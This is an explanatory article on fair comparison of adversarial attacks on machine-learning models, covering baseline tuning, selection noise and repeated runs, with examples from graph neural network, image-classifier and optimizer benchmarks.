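# Fair comparison of adversarial attacks: tuning the baselines and averaging over repeated runs

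## What does it mean to say that one attack beats another?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's data that causes the model to make errors. The change is usually small, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, a reworded spam message, or a false friendship in a social network. Researchers study attacks partly because criminals might use them and partly to test models. A paper that introduces a new attack usually includes a table in which the new attack causes more errors than older ones, which serve as baselines. Readers conclude from the table that the new attack is stronger. Whether that conclusion is justified depends above all on how much effort the researchers put into setting up the baselines and how often they repeated the experiment, which the table rarely shows.

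### One false citation

A citation network is a graph whose nodes are papers and whose edges are citations between them. Cora, a standard test case, has 2,708 papers, 5,069 edges and seven topics. Each paper has a record of the words it contains. In node classification, a model is given the correct topics for some of the papers and has to predict the rest.

A graph neural network does this by combining a paper's own words with those of the papers it is linked to. In the common design known as a graph convolutional network, or GCN, the calculation is

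Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

where X holds the words, Â holds the links (each paper also counts as its own neighbour), W₁ and W₂ are the weights that training finds, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Z gives the probability of each topic for each paper. Every multiplication by Â mixes a paper with its neighbours, so after two of them the neighbours' neighbours count as well.

An attacker exploits that mixing. For example, a toy model might sort papers into two topics, theory and neural networks. It gives each paper a score based on its words, from 0 (surely theory) to 1 (surely neural networks), then averages that score with those of the paper's neighbours. If the average is above 0.5, it labels the paper neural networks. A theory paper scores 0.4 and its only neighbour scores 0.3, so the average is 0.35 and the label is right. If an attacker adds a single link to a paper that scores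 1, the average rises to about 0.57 and the label flips, although the paper's text has not changed. If the paper had ten neighbours at 0.3, the same link would move the average only from 0.31 to 0.37, and the attack would fail.

The first attack of this kind on graph neural networks was Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, aimed at one chosen paper at a time. They limited the attacker with a perturbation budget Δ, the largest number of changes allowed:

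Σ|X − X′| + Σ|A − A′| ≤ Δ

Here A is the table of links, X is the table of words, and the primes mark the altered versions. The sums count the changed entries, with each link counted once. For images, a budget more often limits how much any pixel may change. Zügner and his co-authors gave each target a budget equal to its number of links plus two, because the predicted labels of well-connected papers are harder to change, as in the toy case.

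### When the attacker acts, and what they know

An evasion attack alters the input to a model already trained on clean data, while a poisoning attack alters the data before the model trains on it. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning more realistic for citation networks, since the model normally trains on the whole graph, including the papers whose topics it must predict.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three types of attack by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attacks assume a lot of knowledge, but they let a tester see how well a model holds up against the worst possible adversary.

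The victim is the model whose errors are counted. A gray-box attacker who cannot see inside the victim can train a substitute, called the surrogate, and attack that instead, hoping that the same changes also cause errors in the victim. Nettack does this with a surrogate that is a GCN without the function σ, which simplifies the formula above to softmax(Â² X W). The algorithm scores each permitted change by how far it would push the target towards a wrong topic in the surrogate, makes the most damaging one, and repeats from the altered graph until the budget runs out. The victim is not involved until these changes are complete.

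### Counting successes

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, which for graph nodes is also called the misclassification rate:

attack success rate = targets the victim mislabels after the attack ÷ targets attacked

This measure suits attacks on chosen nodes. Other attacks, such as the one in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, a 2019 follow-up from the Nettack group, try to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph, so overall accuracy is the natural measure for them.

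Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-tested six published attacks along with L¹D-RND, a partly random attack of their own that takes little computation. For each of the smaller graphs, they made five random splits of the papers into a training part (10 per cent), a validation part for choosing settings (10 per cent) and a test part for the final measurement (80 per cent). They did three runs on each split. A run is one complete execution of training, attack and measurement, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the model's starting weights. Each run had 50 targets, all of which the victim had labelled correctly before the attack, so every rate is based on 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 attempts.

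With a budget of one edge, against an ordinary GCN on Cora, the attacks scored as follows.

| Attack | Evasion (%) | Poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 32.80 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 33.47 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 31.73 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 33.33 |
| FGA | 27.87 | 30.00 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 29.33 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.20 | 15.47 |

One flipped edge is thus enough to mislabel more than a quarter of the targets under any of the six published attacks. The attack with the most successes depends on the setting. PR-BCD leads Nettack by 241 to 222 under evasion, but Nettack leads by 251 to 246 under poisoning. Under evasion, the gap between the two is 2.5 percentage points, but single runs typically stray further than that from their average, with standard deviations of four to five points. Averaging fifteen runs reduces this variation, but an author who ran each attack only once could easily have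 found the opposite order.

### Three sets of settings

A hyperparameter is a setting someone fixes before a procedure starts, unlike weights, which a model learns during training. An experiment like this one has three sets of hyperparameters, and papers often use "tuning" for all three without distinguishing them.

The attack also has its own settings, including the number of steps, the size of each step and the loss function it tries to increase. These can make a large difference to how well it works. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that Metattack, another graph attack, could be weaker with Adam, a popular rule for turning gradients into updates, and more effective with plain gradient descent.

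The surrogate and victim models each have settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Ngo and colleagues chose these by grid search, trying every combination from a fixed list of values and keeping the one that was most accurate on the validation papers of the clean graph. They tried three values per setting, varying seven settings for the GCN victim (3⁷ = 2,187 combinations) and five for the GCN surrogate (3⁵ = 243). Their list of searched values includes none of the attacks' own settings.

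The authors performed model selection on every model, both those that the attacks learn from and those that they target. A reader could mistake this for tuning the attacks themselves. Even the surrogates were chosen for how well they classify, and the surrogate that labels papers most accurately may not be the one that leads an attack to the most damaging edge.

An attacker chooses the settings of both the attack and the surrogate model, so a comparison can reasonably let each attack use its own. The attacker doesn't choose the victim model's settings, so a fair comparison tests every attack against victims configured the same way. Those settings can change how easy a victim is to attack. On Cora, Ngo and colleagues found that victims with properly selected settings were generally easier to attack than victims with fixed ones. On PubMed, a larger citation network, they were sometimes harder.

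### From a table to a claim

The claim that one attack beats another is about graphs, victims and random seeds beyond those tested. The measured rates, such as those for 750 targets in Cora, are estimates of how the two attacks would do in those untested cases. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, and attack papers seldom state theirs.

The extrapolation can fail badly. Nettack and PR-BCD perform about equally well on Cora, but they differ greatly on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages tend to have different labels, unlike in Cora. Against a GCN on Squirrel, when each attack could flip one edge, Nettack's evasion rate fell to 1.87% while PR-BCD's rose to 69.87%. Even the partly random attack reached about 25%.

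A misclassification rate also means little without its set-up. In the original 2018 Nettack experiments on a version of Cora, retrained GCNs misclassified 99% of the targets after the attack. Ngo and colleagues report 33% for the same attack, also with retraining. The figures are compatible because the 2018 attack could change words as well as links, had a budget of at least three changes for any connected paper, and faced a different selection of targets. The 2018 rate also includes some help from the model's existing errors, since it mislabelled 10% of the targets on the clean graph. Copying the 99% into a new table beside a competitor's one-edge result would therefore compare budgets rather than attacks.

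Whether a claim that one attack beats another holds up depends partly on two practices: searching the competitors' settings as seriously as the new attack's, and repeating the whole experiment over several splits and seeds, then reporting the average with its spread. Neither can replace the other. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help a competitor that starts from a poor configuration. Even a thousand runs would only give a very precise estimate of how that attack performs with poor settings.

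### Why authors tune their own attack harder

Researchers who propose a new attack choose which attacks to compare it with, get them running and decide when they are running well enough. People who propose new methods for training neural networks do the same, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes how their comparisons can be unfair even when no one intends it. For example, a researcher might choose a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without checking whether it suits the baselines. Worse, the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to give the most impressive results.

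Authors whose own attack does badly suspect a bug or a poor step size and look for it. Nothing prompts them to recheck a competitor's attack that does badly, because that is the result they were hoping for. All the extra time therefore goes into improving their own attack.

There is some direct evidence of the habit, though it comes from ordinary image classification. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), a study of learning from small datasets, found that a carefully tuned standard classifier beat the baseline figures in earlier papers by large margins. It explained that researchers usually tune the method they propose and leave the baseline on defaults that worked for large datasets. The comparison was imperfect, since the data splits and training procedures differed from paper to paper. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), a study of how human skill affects training, found that tuning alone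 made even experts' results differ by as much as 5%, a gap that could be mistaken for the effect of a better method. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, notes that which of two methods performs better can depend on the hyperparameters chosen.

For graph attacks, Ngo and colleagues say outright that authors frequently test new attacks under more favourable conditions than the baselines.

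A competing attack's inventors chose its default settings for the models they had at the time, so those settings are not a neutral choice for a comparison on other models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about testing defences, meaning models built to withstand attack. Existing attacks and their settings have been fitted to existing defences, and may well work poorly or fail against a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training by trial and error, says that a strong baseline should receive at least as much care and computation as the new method, with the tuning budget stated so that readers can check.

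### Who pays for a wrong ranking

Undeserved wins in attack papers matter because other researchers use the attacks to measure robustness. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attack searches for the failure, so it can reveal one that random trials would probably miss.

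We learn much less from an attack's failure than from its success because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues put it, an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. If a model keeps 80% accuracy under attack, its accuracy against the best possible attack within the same budget is 80% or lower, and it could be much lower if the attack was weak. They re-tested seven defences for graph neural networks with attacks built specifically against each one. Most of the defences were little or no better than an undefended GCN, and the accuracy of one fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Better tuning was only part of the reason, since the attacks were also designed with exact knowledge of how each defence worked. But Mujkanovic and colleagues did tune the attacks' hyperparameters, and they call that step essential.

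An engineer with enough computing time to test a model with only one or two attacks would sensibly choose the attack at the top of the published tables. If that attack ranks first because nobody tuned its competitors, the engineer runs the weaker test, and the model looks safer than it is.

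## How can unequal tuning favour an attack that is no better?

Suppose two attacks, A and B, are equally good. For both, the configurations (combinations of settings) a researcher might try have success rates, measured as the share of targets on which the attack succeeds, that follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The inventor of A tries ten configurations of it and keeps the best, but runs B once, with the settings that came with its code.

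A will very probably win. If B's settings amount to a random pick, the inventor has drawn eleven configurations from the same bell curve, ten for A and one for B, and each is equally likely to be the best. B wins only if its one configuration is the best of the eleven, so A has a ten in eleven chance of winning.

### How much ten tries add

The size of the win depends on how high the best of n draws tends to be. The best draw is below x only if all n draws are below x. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is below x, and the draws are independent, then the probability that all of them are is F(x)ⁿ. The derivative of F(x)ⁿ is the probability density of the best draw, n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where f is the density of a single draw. Averaging x over that density gives the expected maximum:

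E[best of n] = ∫ x n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this reduces to

E[best of n] = μ + mₙσ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A short programming note, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n such draws. The curve is symmetric, so mₙ is half that distance.

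| Configurations tried (n) | mₙ | Expected best success rate (%) | Chance of beating one try of an equal attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 47.7 | 91 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 51.2 | 98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 52.5 | 99 |

Going from one try to ten adds 7.7 points, while going from ten to a hundred adds only 4.8 more. An untuned competitor therefore loses far more than one that got half as many tries as the new attack. The gain from tuning is proportional to σ, so if an attack hardly responds to its settings and σ is 1 point, ten tries add only about 1.5 points.

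Real comparisons usually disadvantage B a little less than this. Neighbouring points on a search grid tend to give similar results, so testing ten of them gives less of an advantage than ten independent draws would. B's default settings are also likely to be better than a random pick, even if its inventors chose them for other models. But an effect much smaller than 7.7 points can still matter, since the gap between PR-BCD and Nettack under evasion on Cora was 2.5 points.

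A's gain is real in the sense that its winning configuration will still succeed on about 47.7% of new targets. But it would be a mistake to credit the attack rather than the search, because ten tries of B would have produced the same gain.

### How luck adds to the score

So far each configuration's success rate has been known exactly. In practice a researcher estimates it from a limited number of targets, and the estimate contains luck. Suppose now that the settings make no difference at all, so that every configuration truly succeeds on 30% of targets, and that the researcher scores each one on 50 targets. The standard error of each score is

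√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points. The best of ten scores will then be about 30 + 1.54 × 6.5 = 40%. The search has achieved nothing, yet the attack appears to have gained ten points. This apparent gain is selection noise.

Fresh targets expose it. Write each configuration's measured score as S = T + e, where T is its true success rate and e is the error from testing on a limited sample. If an asterisk marks the configuration with the highest score, then

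E[S\*] = E[T\*] + E[e\*]

The error e averages zero over all configurations, but E[e\*] is positive because picking the highest score favours lucky configurations. When the researcher tests the chosen configuration on fresh targets, it gets a new error, which had no influence on the choice and so averages zero. The expected score on fresh targets is therefore E[T\*], which includes any real gain from the search but not the inflation from selection noise.

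In most searches, scores vary because of both real differences between configurations and sampling error. In the attack A example, the true rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each configuration is scored on 50 targets, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. Variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.9²) ≈ 8.5 points. The expected fraction of the winner's lead over the average that is real is 5² ÷ (5² + 6.9²), or about a third. With ten configurations, the expected results are as follows.

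| Targets used to score each configuration | Winner's score on those targets (%) | Winner's score on fresh targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.1 | 44.5 |
| 750 | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| Unlimited | 47.7 | 47.7 |

Noise inflates the winning configuration's score. It also makes the search worse at finding good configurations, which is why the real gain with 50 targets is only 4.5 points instead of 7.7.

A researcher who tunes their own attack, A, on the same 50 targets used in the final table, and runs B once, would therefore expect to report 53% for A and 40% for B even if the two attacks were equally good. Testing on fresh targets would cut A's lead to 4.5 points, and removing the rest would require a similar search for B.

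These figures assume that the configurations' random errors are independent. If the researcher tests all ten on the same 50 targets, the errors are correlated, because an easy target is easy for most configurations. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the selection noise by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of ten variations that all have a true success rate of 30% would appear to reach 37% instead of 40%.

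The same problem arises on public leaderboards for language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best. In its simulations, the expected top score rose as the number of private variants increased to 50. Meta tested 27 variants before one release. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how much 27 tries matter when the variants are similar. In their scenarios, the 27 needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent variants, so similarity reduces selection noise but doesn't remove the need to correct for it.

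### How large selection noise is in practice

In the classic study, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared three classifiers on thirteen small datasets, most of them split into training and test data in 100 different ways. They found no evidence that any of the three was better when they chose every classifier's settings afresh on each split's training data.

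Cawley and Talbot then gave only one of the three methods, kernel ridge regression, a shortcut that was common in the literature. They chose its settings on each of the first five splits, took the median, and used those values for all 100. On a heart-disease dataset, this lowered its error rate from 16.7% to 15.7%. Across the thirteen datasets, kernel ridge regression now beat both rivals at the 95% significance level, a result they describe as entirely spurious. Some of the test data had already helped to choose the settings, but this doesn't fully explain the advantage, which persisted on artificial data where no test example was reused. The median of five choices is also steadier than the single choice the rivals used.

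Another common shortcut is to choose the settings once using all the data, before splitting it for testing. This made the classifier look better on all thirteen datasets, by up to 1.19 points on a breast cancer dataset. Good classifiers often differed by less than that on these datasets.

Cawley and Talbot also showed that a longer search can do harm. They replaced a classifier that had one scale setting with a version that had a separate scale for each input. The more flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so its best configuration can't be worse. But on the heart data the error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%, even though the flexible version did better on the criterion used to choose the settings. With thirteen scales to adjust and only 170 training examples, the search had fitted the noise.

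More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much researchers gain by choosing settings on the test data, which textbooks advise against. For each model, they tried 30 random configurations, picked the best on the test data and the best on separate validation data, and compared the test scores of the two. They repeated this 30 times. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, choosing on the test data raised average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset about whether two sentences mean the same, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

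The inflation was small partly because the same configuration often performed best on both sets of data. This happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only about one in nine on MRPC. When every model's settings were chosen on the test data, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and only two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

This is good evidence that selection noise matters little if every method gets the same amount of it and the test set is large. Comparisons of attacks may not meet either condition. Configuration scores based on 50 targets are far noisier than scores based on thousands of photographs. And a researcher who tunes only the new attack is mixing two procedures, which Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge favours the method tuned on test data.

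Treating methods equally can still favour one of them, because a flawed protocol can give more help to methods with noisier searches. When Cawley and Talbot gave the median shortcut to two of their classifiers, it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than the other on five of the thirteen datasets.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Enough fresh data removes selection noise but not the real gain from search. The effects of that gain were clear in research on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven of the many competing versions the same basic architecture and tried 100 random configurations of each on four image datasets. Reproducing the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

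They then estimated the expected best score for each version after a given number of tries. No version was consistently ahead, and a "bad" one with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They concluded that reporting only the best score is meaningless, and that researchers should compare the distribution of best scores at a fixed budget. Some differences remained after tuning. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the best scores ranged from 30 to about 66, where lower is better.

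Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this advice into a simple curve. It plots the expected best validation score against the number of configurations tried, and it needs no further experiments, because the results of one random search are enough:

E[best of n] ≈ Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here v runs over the scores the search recorded, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of them no higher than v. The bracketed term is the probability that v is the best of n draws. For example, if three configurations of an attack scored 30%, 40% and 50%, the probabilities that each is the best of two draws are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 44.4%.

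That figure is slightly too low because the formula allows both draws to pick the same configuration. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased one. In the example, averaging over the three possible pairs of different configurations gives 46.7%. The correction matters most when n is close to the number of configurations tried.

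Dodge and colleagues found that which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many configurations are tried. They ran 50 random configurations of two classifiers on a dataset of film reviews. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected score up to about ten tries, and a neural network had the higher one after that, so researchers could honestly report either as the better method.

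They also estimated how much tuning it would take to reach published scores. In the paper that introduced a model called DGEM, the simplest baseline's reported score could be expected after trying two random settings, while DGEM's would take twenty. With more tuning, all of the models did substantially better than reported. Readers of most papers couldn't have checked for such a difference in tuning. Of 50 papers sampled from a leading 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried.

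The curves imply that a method that wins with the smaller tuning budget would still win if it were tuned more. A win with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers to resist attacks, comes close to the safer arrangement, in which the proposed method has the smaller budget. It uses one fixed set of settings for its own method on all datasets, adjusts the baselines where necessary, and reports spending at least as much search time on many of the baselines as on its own method.

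### Why identical settings don't make a comparison fair

Giving each method the same number of tries can still be unfair if the search covers the wrong settings. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, demonstrated this by repeating a well-known comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. When they tuned only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, the difference essentially vanished.

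Error bars didn't reveal the problem, because they show only how much results vary within the chosen search, not what another search would have found. Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. They imagine a demon who can pick any search grid and any random seeds within a fixed amount of computing time. A comparison is trustworthy only if the demon can't make it support both a conclusion and its opposite. They proved that a modified form of random search can pass this test. Passing guarantees that the conclusions are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

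Giving all methods the same settings favours whichever method those settings suit. This has distorted research on LoRA, a way of adapting a language model by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants presented results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned nine variants and the original LoRA over a wide range. The best learning rates differed by as much as tenfold, but the best scores were generally within 1 to 2% of one another. In one experiment, all ten were within 0.84%.

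*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared the variant LoRA-GA with the original LoRA at a very low learning rate. LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the original scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times larger, so it could still learn at a rate much too low for the original. Leads like this often disappeared once the researchers tried the full range of learning rates. Similarly, one attack could beat another at a shared step size because that step size suits it better.

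Better tuning sometimes shrinks a claimed advantage without removing it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested ten alternatives to AdamW, long the standard optimizer for training language models. Papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast, enough to account for many of those claims. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and for the largest model they trained, the advantage was about 1.1 times.

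Re-tuning only some of the baselines can also make a comparison unfair. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), researchers tuned one type of network for predicting physical simulations separately on each of 17 tasks. With the same 12-hour limit as the published baselines, it beat both earlier results for networks of its kind on 15 tasks, in one case with an error at least 75 times smaller. The researchers did not conclude that it was better than the other kind of network in the benchmark, because nobody had tuned that one with similar care.

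Although the numbers in these studies are specific to classifiers, image generators and optimizers, the reasoning also applies to attacks, because it requires only that success varies with the settings and that somebody picks the best result.

### Does an attack deserve credit for being easy to tune?

A method that works well after little tuning is arguably better in a way that matters, and giving every competitor a long search can hide this. Lucic and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that their random search favours models with fewer settings, and consider this fair because practitioners also find such models easier to tune. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) goes further and proposes that benchmarks include the effort the search takes as well as the best result it finds.

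The objection is right about what to value. Suppose the configurations of a steady attack average a 45% success rate with a standard deviation of 1 point, and those of a sensitive attack average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we try one configuration of each, the steady attack has the higher expected success rate, 45% to 40%. If we try several and keep the best, the two are about equal at six tries each, and at fifty the sensitive attack is ahead, 51% to 47%. A tester who can try only a few configurations should choose the steady attack, but someone who wants to know how badly a model can fail, or who expects an attacker to try many configurations, should choose the sensitive one.

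But this is an argument for comparing the attacks at several equal budgets, not for giving the new attack fifty tries and its competitor one. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of test problems for optimizers, treats ease of tuning as a relevant property of a method and still requires the same computational budget for every method. An author who believes that a new attack needs little tuning can show it by running every attack once on its default settings, then giving each the same small search. In the example that opened this section, A and B were equally easy to tune, and A's 7.7-point lead came entirely from the nine extra tries.

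## How should a competitor's settings be searched?

Giving two attacks the same search is difficult because attacks rarely have the same settings. One may need only a step size, while another has four settings that affect each other. Researchers have to decide which settings to vary, over what range, how many combinations to try and which targets to try them on. Any of these decisions can favour one attack, even if the researchers meant to be fair.

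### What a grid search for every attack can hide

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a new attack on image classifiers and reported tuning all the attacks by grid search to ensure a fair comparison. Their appendix lists the values they searched, so readers can check the search.

The white-box version of the attack competes with two older ones. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong label more likely. It then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit ε, and repeats. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of past directions. The Frank-Wolfe attack uses momentum too, but its step is

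xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ ε sign(mₜ) − γ (xₜ − x₀)

where x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the altered image after t steps, mₜ is the running average and γ is a step size between 0 and 1. The last term pulls the image back towards the original.

In the black-box version, the attacker can't calculate the direction, so it must estimate it by querying the model at random points near the image. This adds two settings, the number of points and their distance from the image. The competing attacks, NES-PGD and Bandit, also use queries. The appendix implies the following counts for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, if Chen and colleagues tried every combination.

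| Attack | Values searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, white-box | 9 step sizes × 4 momentum values | 36 |
| MI-FGSM | 6 step sizes × 4 momentum values | 24 |
| PGD | 6 step sizes | 6 |
| Frank-Wolfe, black-box | 9 step sizes × 5 momentum values × 10 numbers of points × 4 distances | 1,800 |
| NES-PGD | 10 step sizes | 10 |
| Bandit | 10 step sizes | 10 |

Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these combinations they ran. If they varied one setting at a time, they tried 28 combinations (9 + 5 + 10 + 4) for the black-box Frank-Wolfe attack instead of 1,800. That is still nearly three times as many as they tried for either competitor, and they left the competitors' other settings at the values their own authors had recommended.

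In the previous section's bell-curve example, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 36 tries beats the average by 10.6 points, the best of 24 by 9.7 and the best of six by 6.3. By this estimate, the smaller grids put MI-FGSM at a disadvantage of about 1 point and PGD about 4. For the black-box attacks, the gain would be about 17 points from 1,800 independent tries and 7.7 from ten. The real difference is probably smaller, since many of the 1,800 combinations are near-duplicates. The Frank-Wolfe attack's reported lead was also large. On MNIST it used about 1,100 queries per image, compared with 5,300 for NES-PGD and 8,700 for Bandit. Unequal tuning may well explain only part of that lead, but the experiment can't show how much.

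The range of values searched can matter more than their number. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distortion limit ε was 0.05, and all three white-box attacks in the table succeeded on every image. The Frank-Wolfe attack had lower distortion, measured as the largest change to any pixel, averaging 0.019 compared with 0.049 for both PGD and MI-FGSM. Its chosen γ was 0.1, so its first step moved each pixel by γε = 0.005. The smallest step in the grid for PGD and MI-FGSM was 0.01, twice as large, and the search selected 0.03 for both, which reaches the limit in two steps.

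If every Frank-Wolfe step pushes a pixel the same way, its total change after T steps is

ε (1 − (1 − γ)ᵀ)

The attack took 4.8 steps on average, which gives 0.05 × (1 − 0.9⁴·⁸) ≈ 0.020, almost exactly the reported distortion, so the small step size is enough to explain it. MI-FGSM with a step of 0.005 couldn't have changed any pixel by more than 0.025 in five steps. It might have needed more steps to succeed, but the grid didn't include that step size. On MNIST, where the search chose a γ of 0.5, the distortions were much closer, at 0.256 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.277 and 0.279 for the rivals.

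Chen and colleagues also don't say what the search optimized for. Success rate can't distinguish between configurations that all reach 100%, and the configuration that needs the fewest steps may not produce the least distortion.

### A search procedure

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. For each attack, list the settings its user is free to choose, including those of any surrogate. Hold the perturbation budget fixed.
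2. Give each setting a range that includes its published default. Space step sizes by ratios (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on) and compare the ranges in the same units.
3. Use the same selection criterion and the same tuning budget for every attack, counting the default as one of the tries.
4. Score the configurations on targets that will play no part in the final results. If the best value is at the edge of its range, extend the range.
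5. Repeat the search for each dataset and each victim, as far as the attacker's knowledge allows.
6. Run the winning configurations on fresh targets. Publish the ranges, the number of configurations tried, the criterion and the chosen values.

Some settings are hard to separate from the perturbation budget. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, re-tested attacks that alter some of a model's training images so that it later responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch. Two of the attacks needed stronger triggers than originally used. One needed about three times as much noise. The other adds fake reflections, and Lukas and Kerschbaum acknowledged that the stronger version might be easier to detect. Trigger strength affects both how well an attack works and how visible it is, so a comparison that tunes it should hold visibility equal.

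Their study mainly compared defences, and it includes one of the more careful searches in this literature. They evaluated over 20 configurations of each of five methods for repairing a poisoned model, with a separate search for each dataset, model design and amount of trusted data. Separate searches matter because the best settings can differ widely between datasets. In their own method, the best weight for one term was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on ImageNet.

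Because they published both the ranges and the chosen values, readers can also see where the search may have been too narrow. On CIFAR-10, the search chose a learning rate of 0.001 for three of the four rival methods. That was the lowest value allowed, so a lower one might have been better. The rate chosen for their own method, 0.01, was well inside the range. One of those three rivals was simple retraining with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and its chosen penalty was also at the edge of its range. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, the six attacks still succeeded 6% to 64% of the time after this retraining, compared with at most 4% after the new method. On ImageNet, where the values chosen for weight decay were inside their ranges, the two methods performed about equally well with the same share of trusted data. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this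 doesn't prove that the edge values caused the CIFAR-10 gap, but a wider search would have been an easy way to check.

The published values for another setting, the penalty that keeps the repaired model close to the original, can't be right as printed. The stated range is 1 million to 20 million, but the chosen values are 20,000 and 150,000. This may be only a misprint or a change of units, and nobody could have noticed it without seeing both the range and the chosen values.

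Scoring every configuration on enough targets can take a lot of compute, and a two-stage search avoids much of it. For example, a researcher could score 20 configurations on 50 targets each, then test the best five on 200 more. This takes 2,000 attacks instead of the 5,000 needed to test all 20 on 250 targets. Using the same targets for every configuration also reduces selection noise (see the previous section).

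### Random and Bayesian search

Each added setting multiplies the size of a full grid. Four settings with five values each make 625 combinations, and a fifth setting makes 3,125. Random search avoids this by drawing each configuration at random from the settings' ranges, so the researcher can choose the number of tries in advance and give every attack the same number.

The number needed for a good result is surprisingly small. The chance that at least one of n random draws is among the best 5% of configurations is

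1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 60 draws. In the black-box Frank-Wolfe grid, 60 random draws would very probably have included one of the best 90 of the 1,800 combinations. Random draws also cover the important settings better. If only the step size matters, the full grid spends 1,800 tries on nine different step sizes, while 60 draws from a continuous range test 60 of them. But random search can't make up for a badly chosen range, because "the best 5%" means the best 5% of whatever the range includes.

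Bayesian search uses earlier results to choose the next configuration to try. It fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried configurations, then picks one whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. This can greatly reduce the number of tries, which helps when each takes a lot of computation, as in a poisoning attack, where every configuration requires retraining a model. HO-FMN uses Bayesian search to tune an existing attack on image classifiers.

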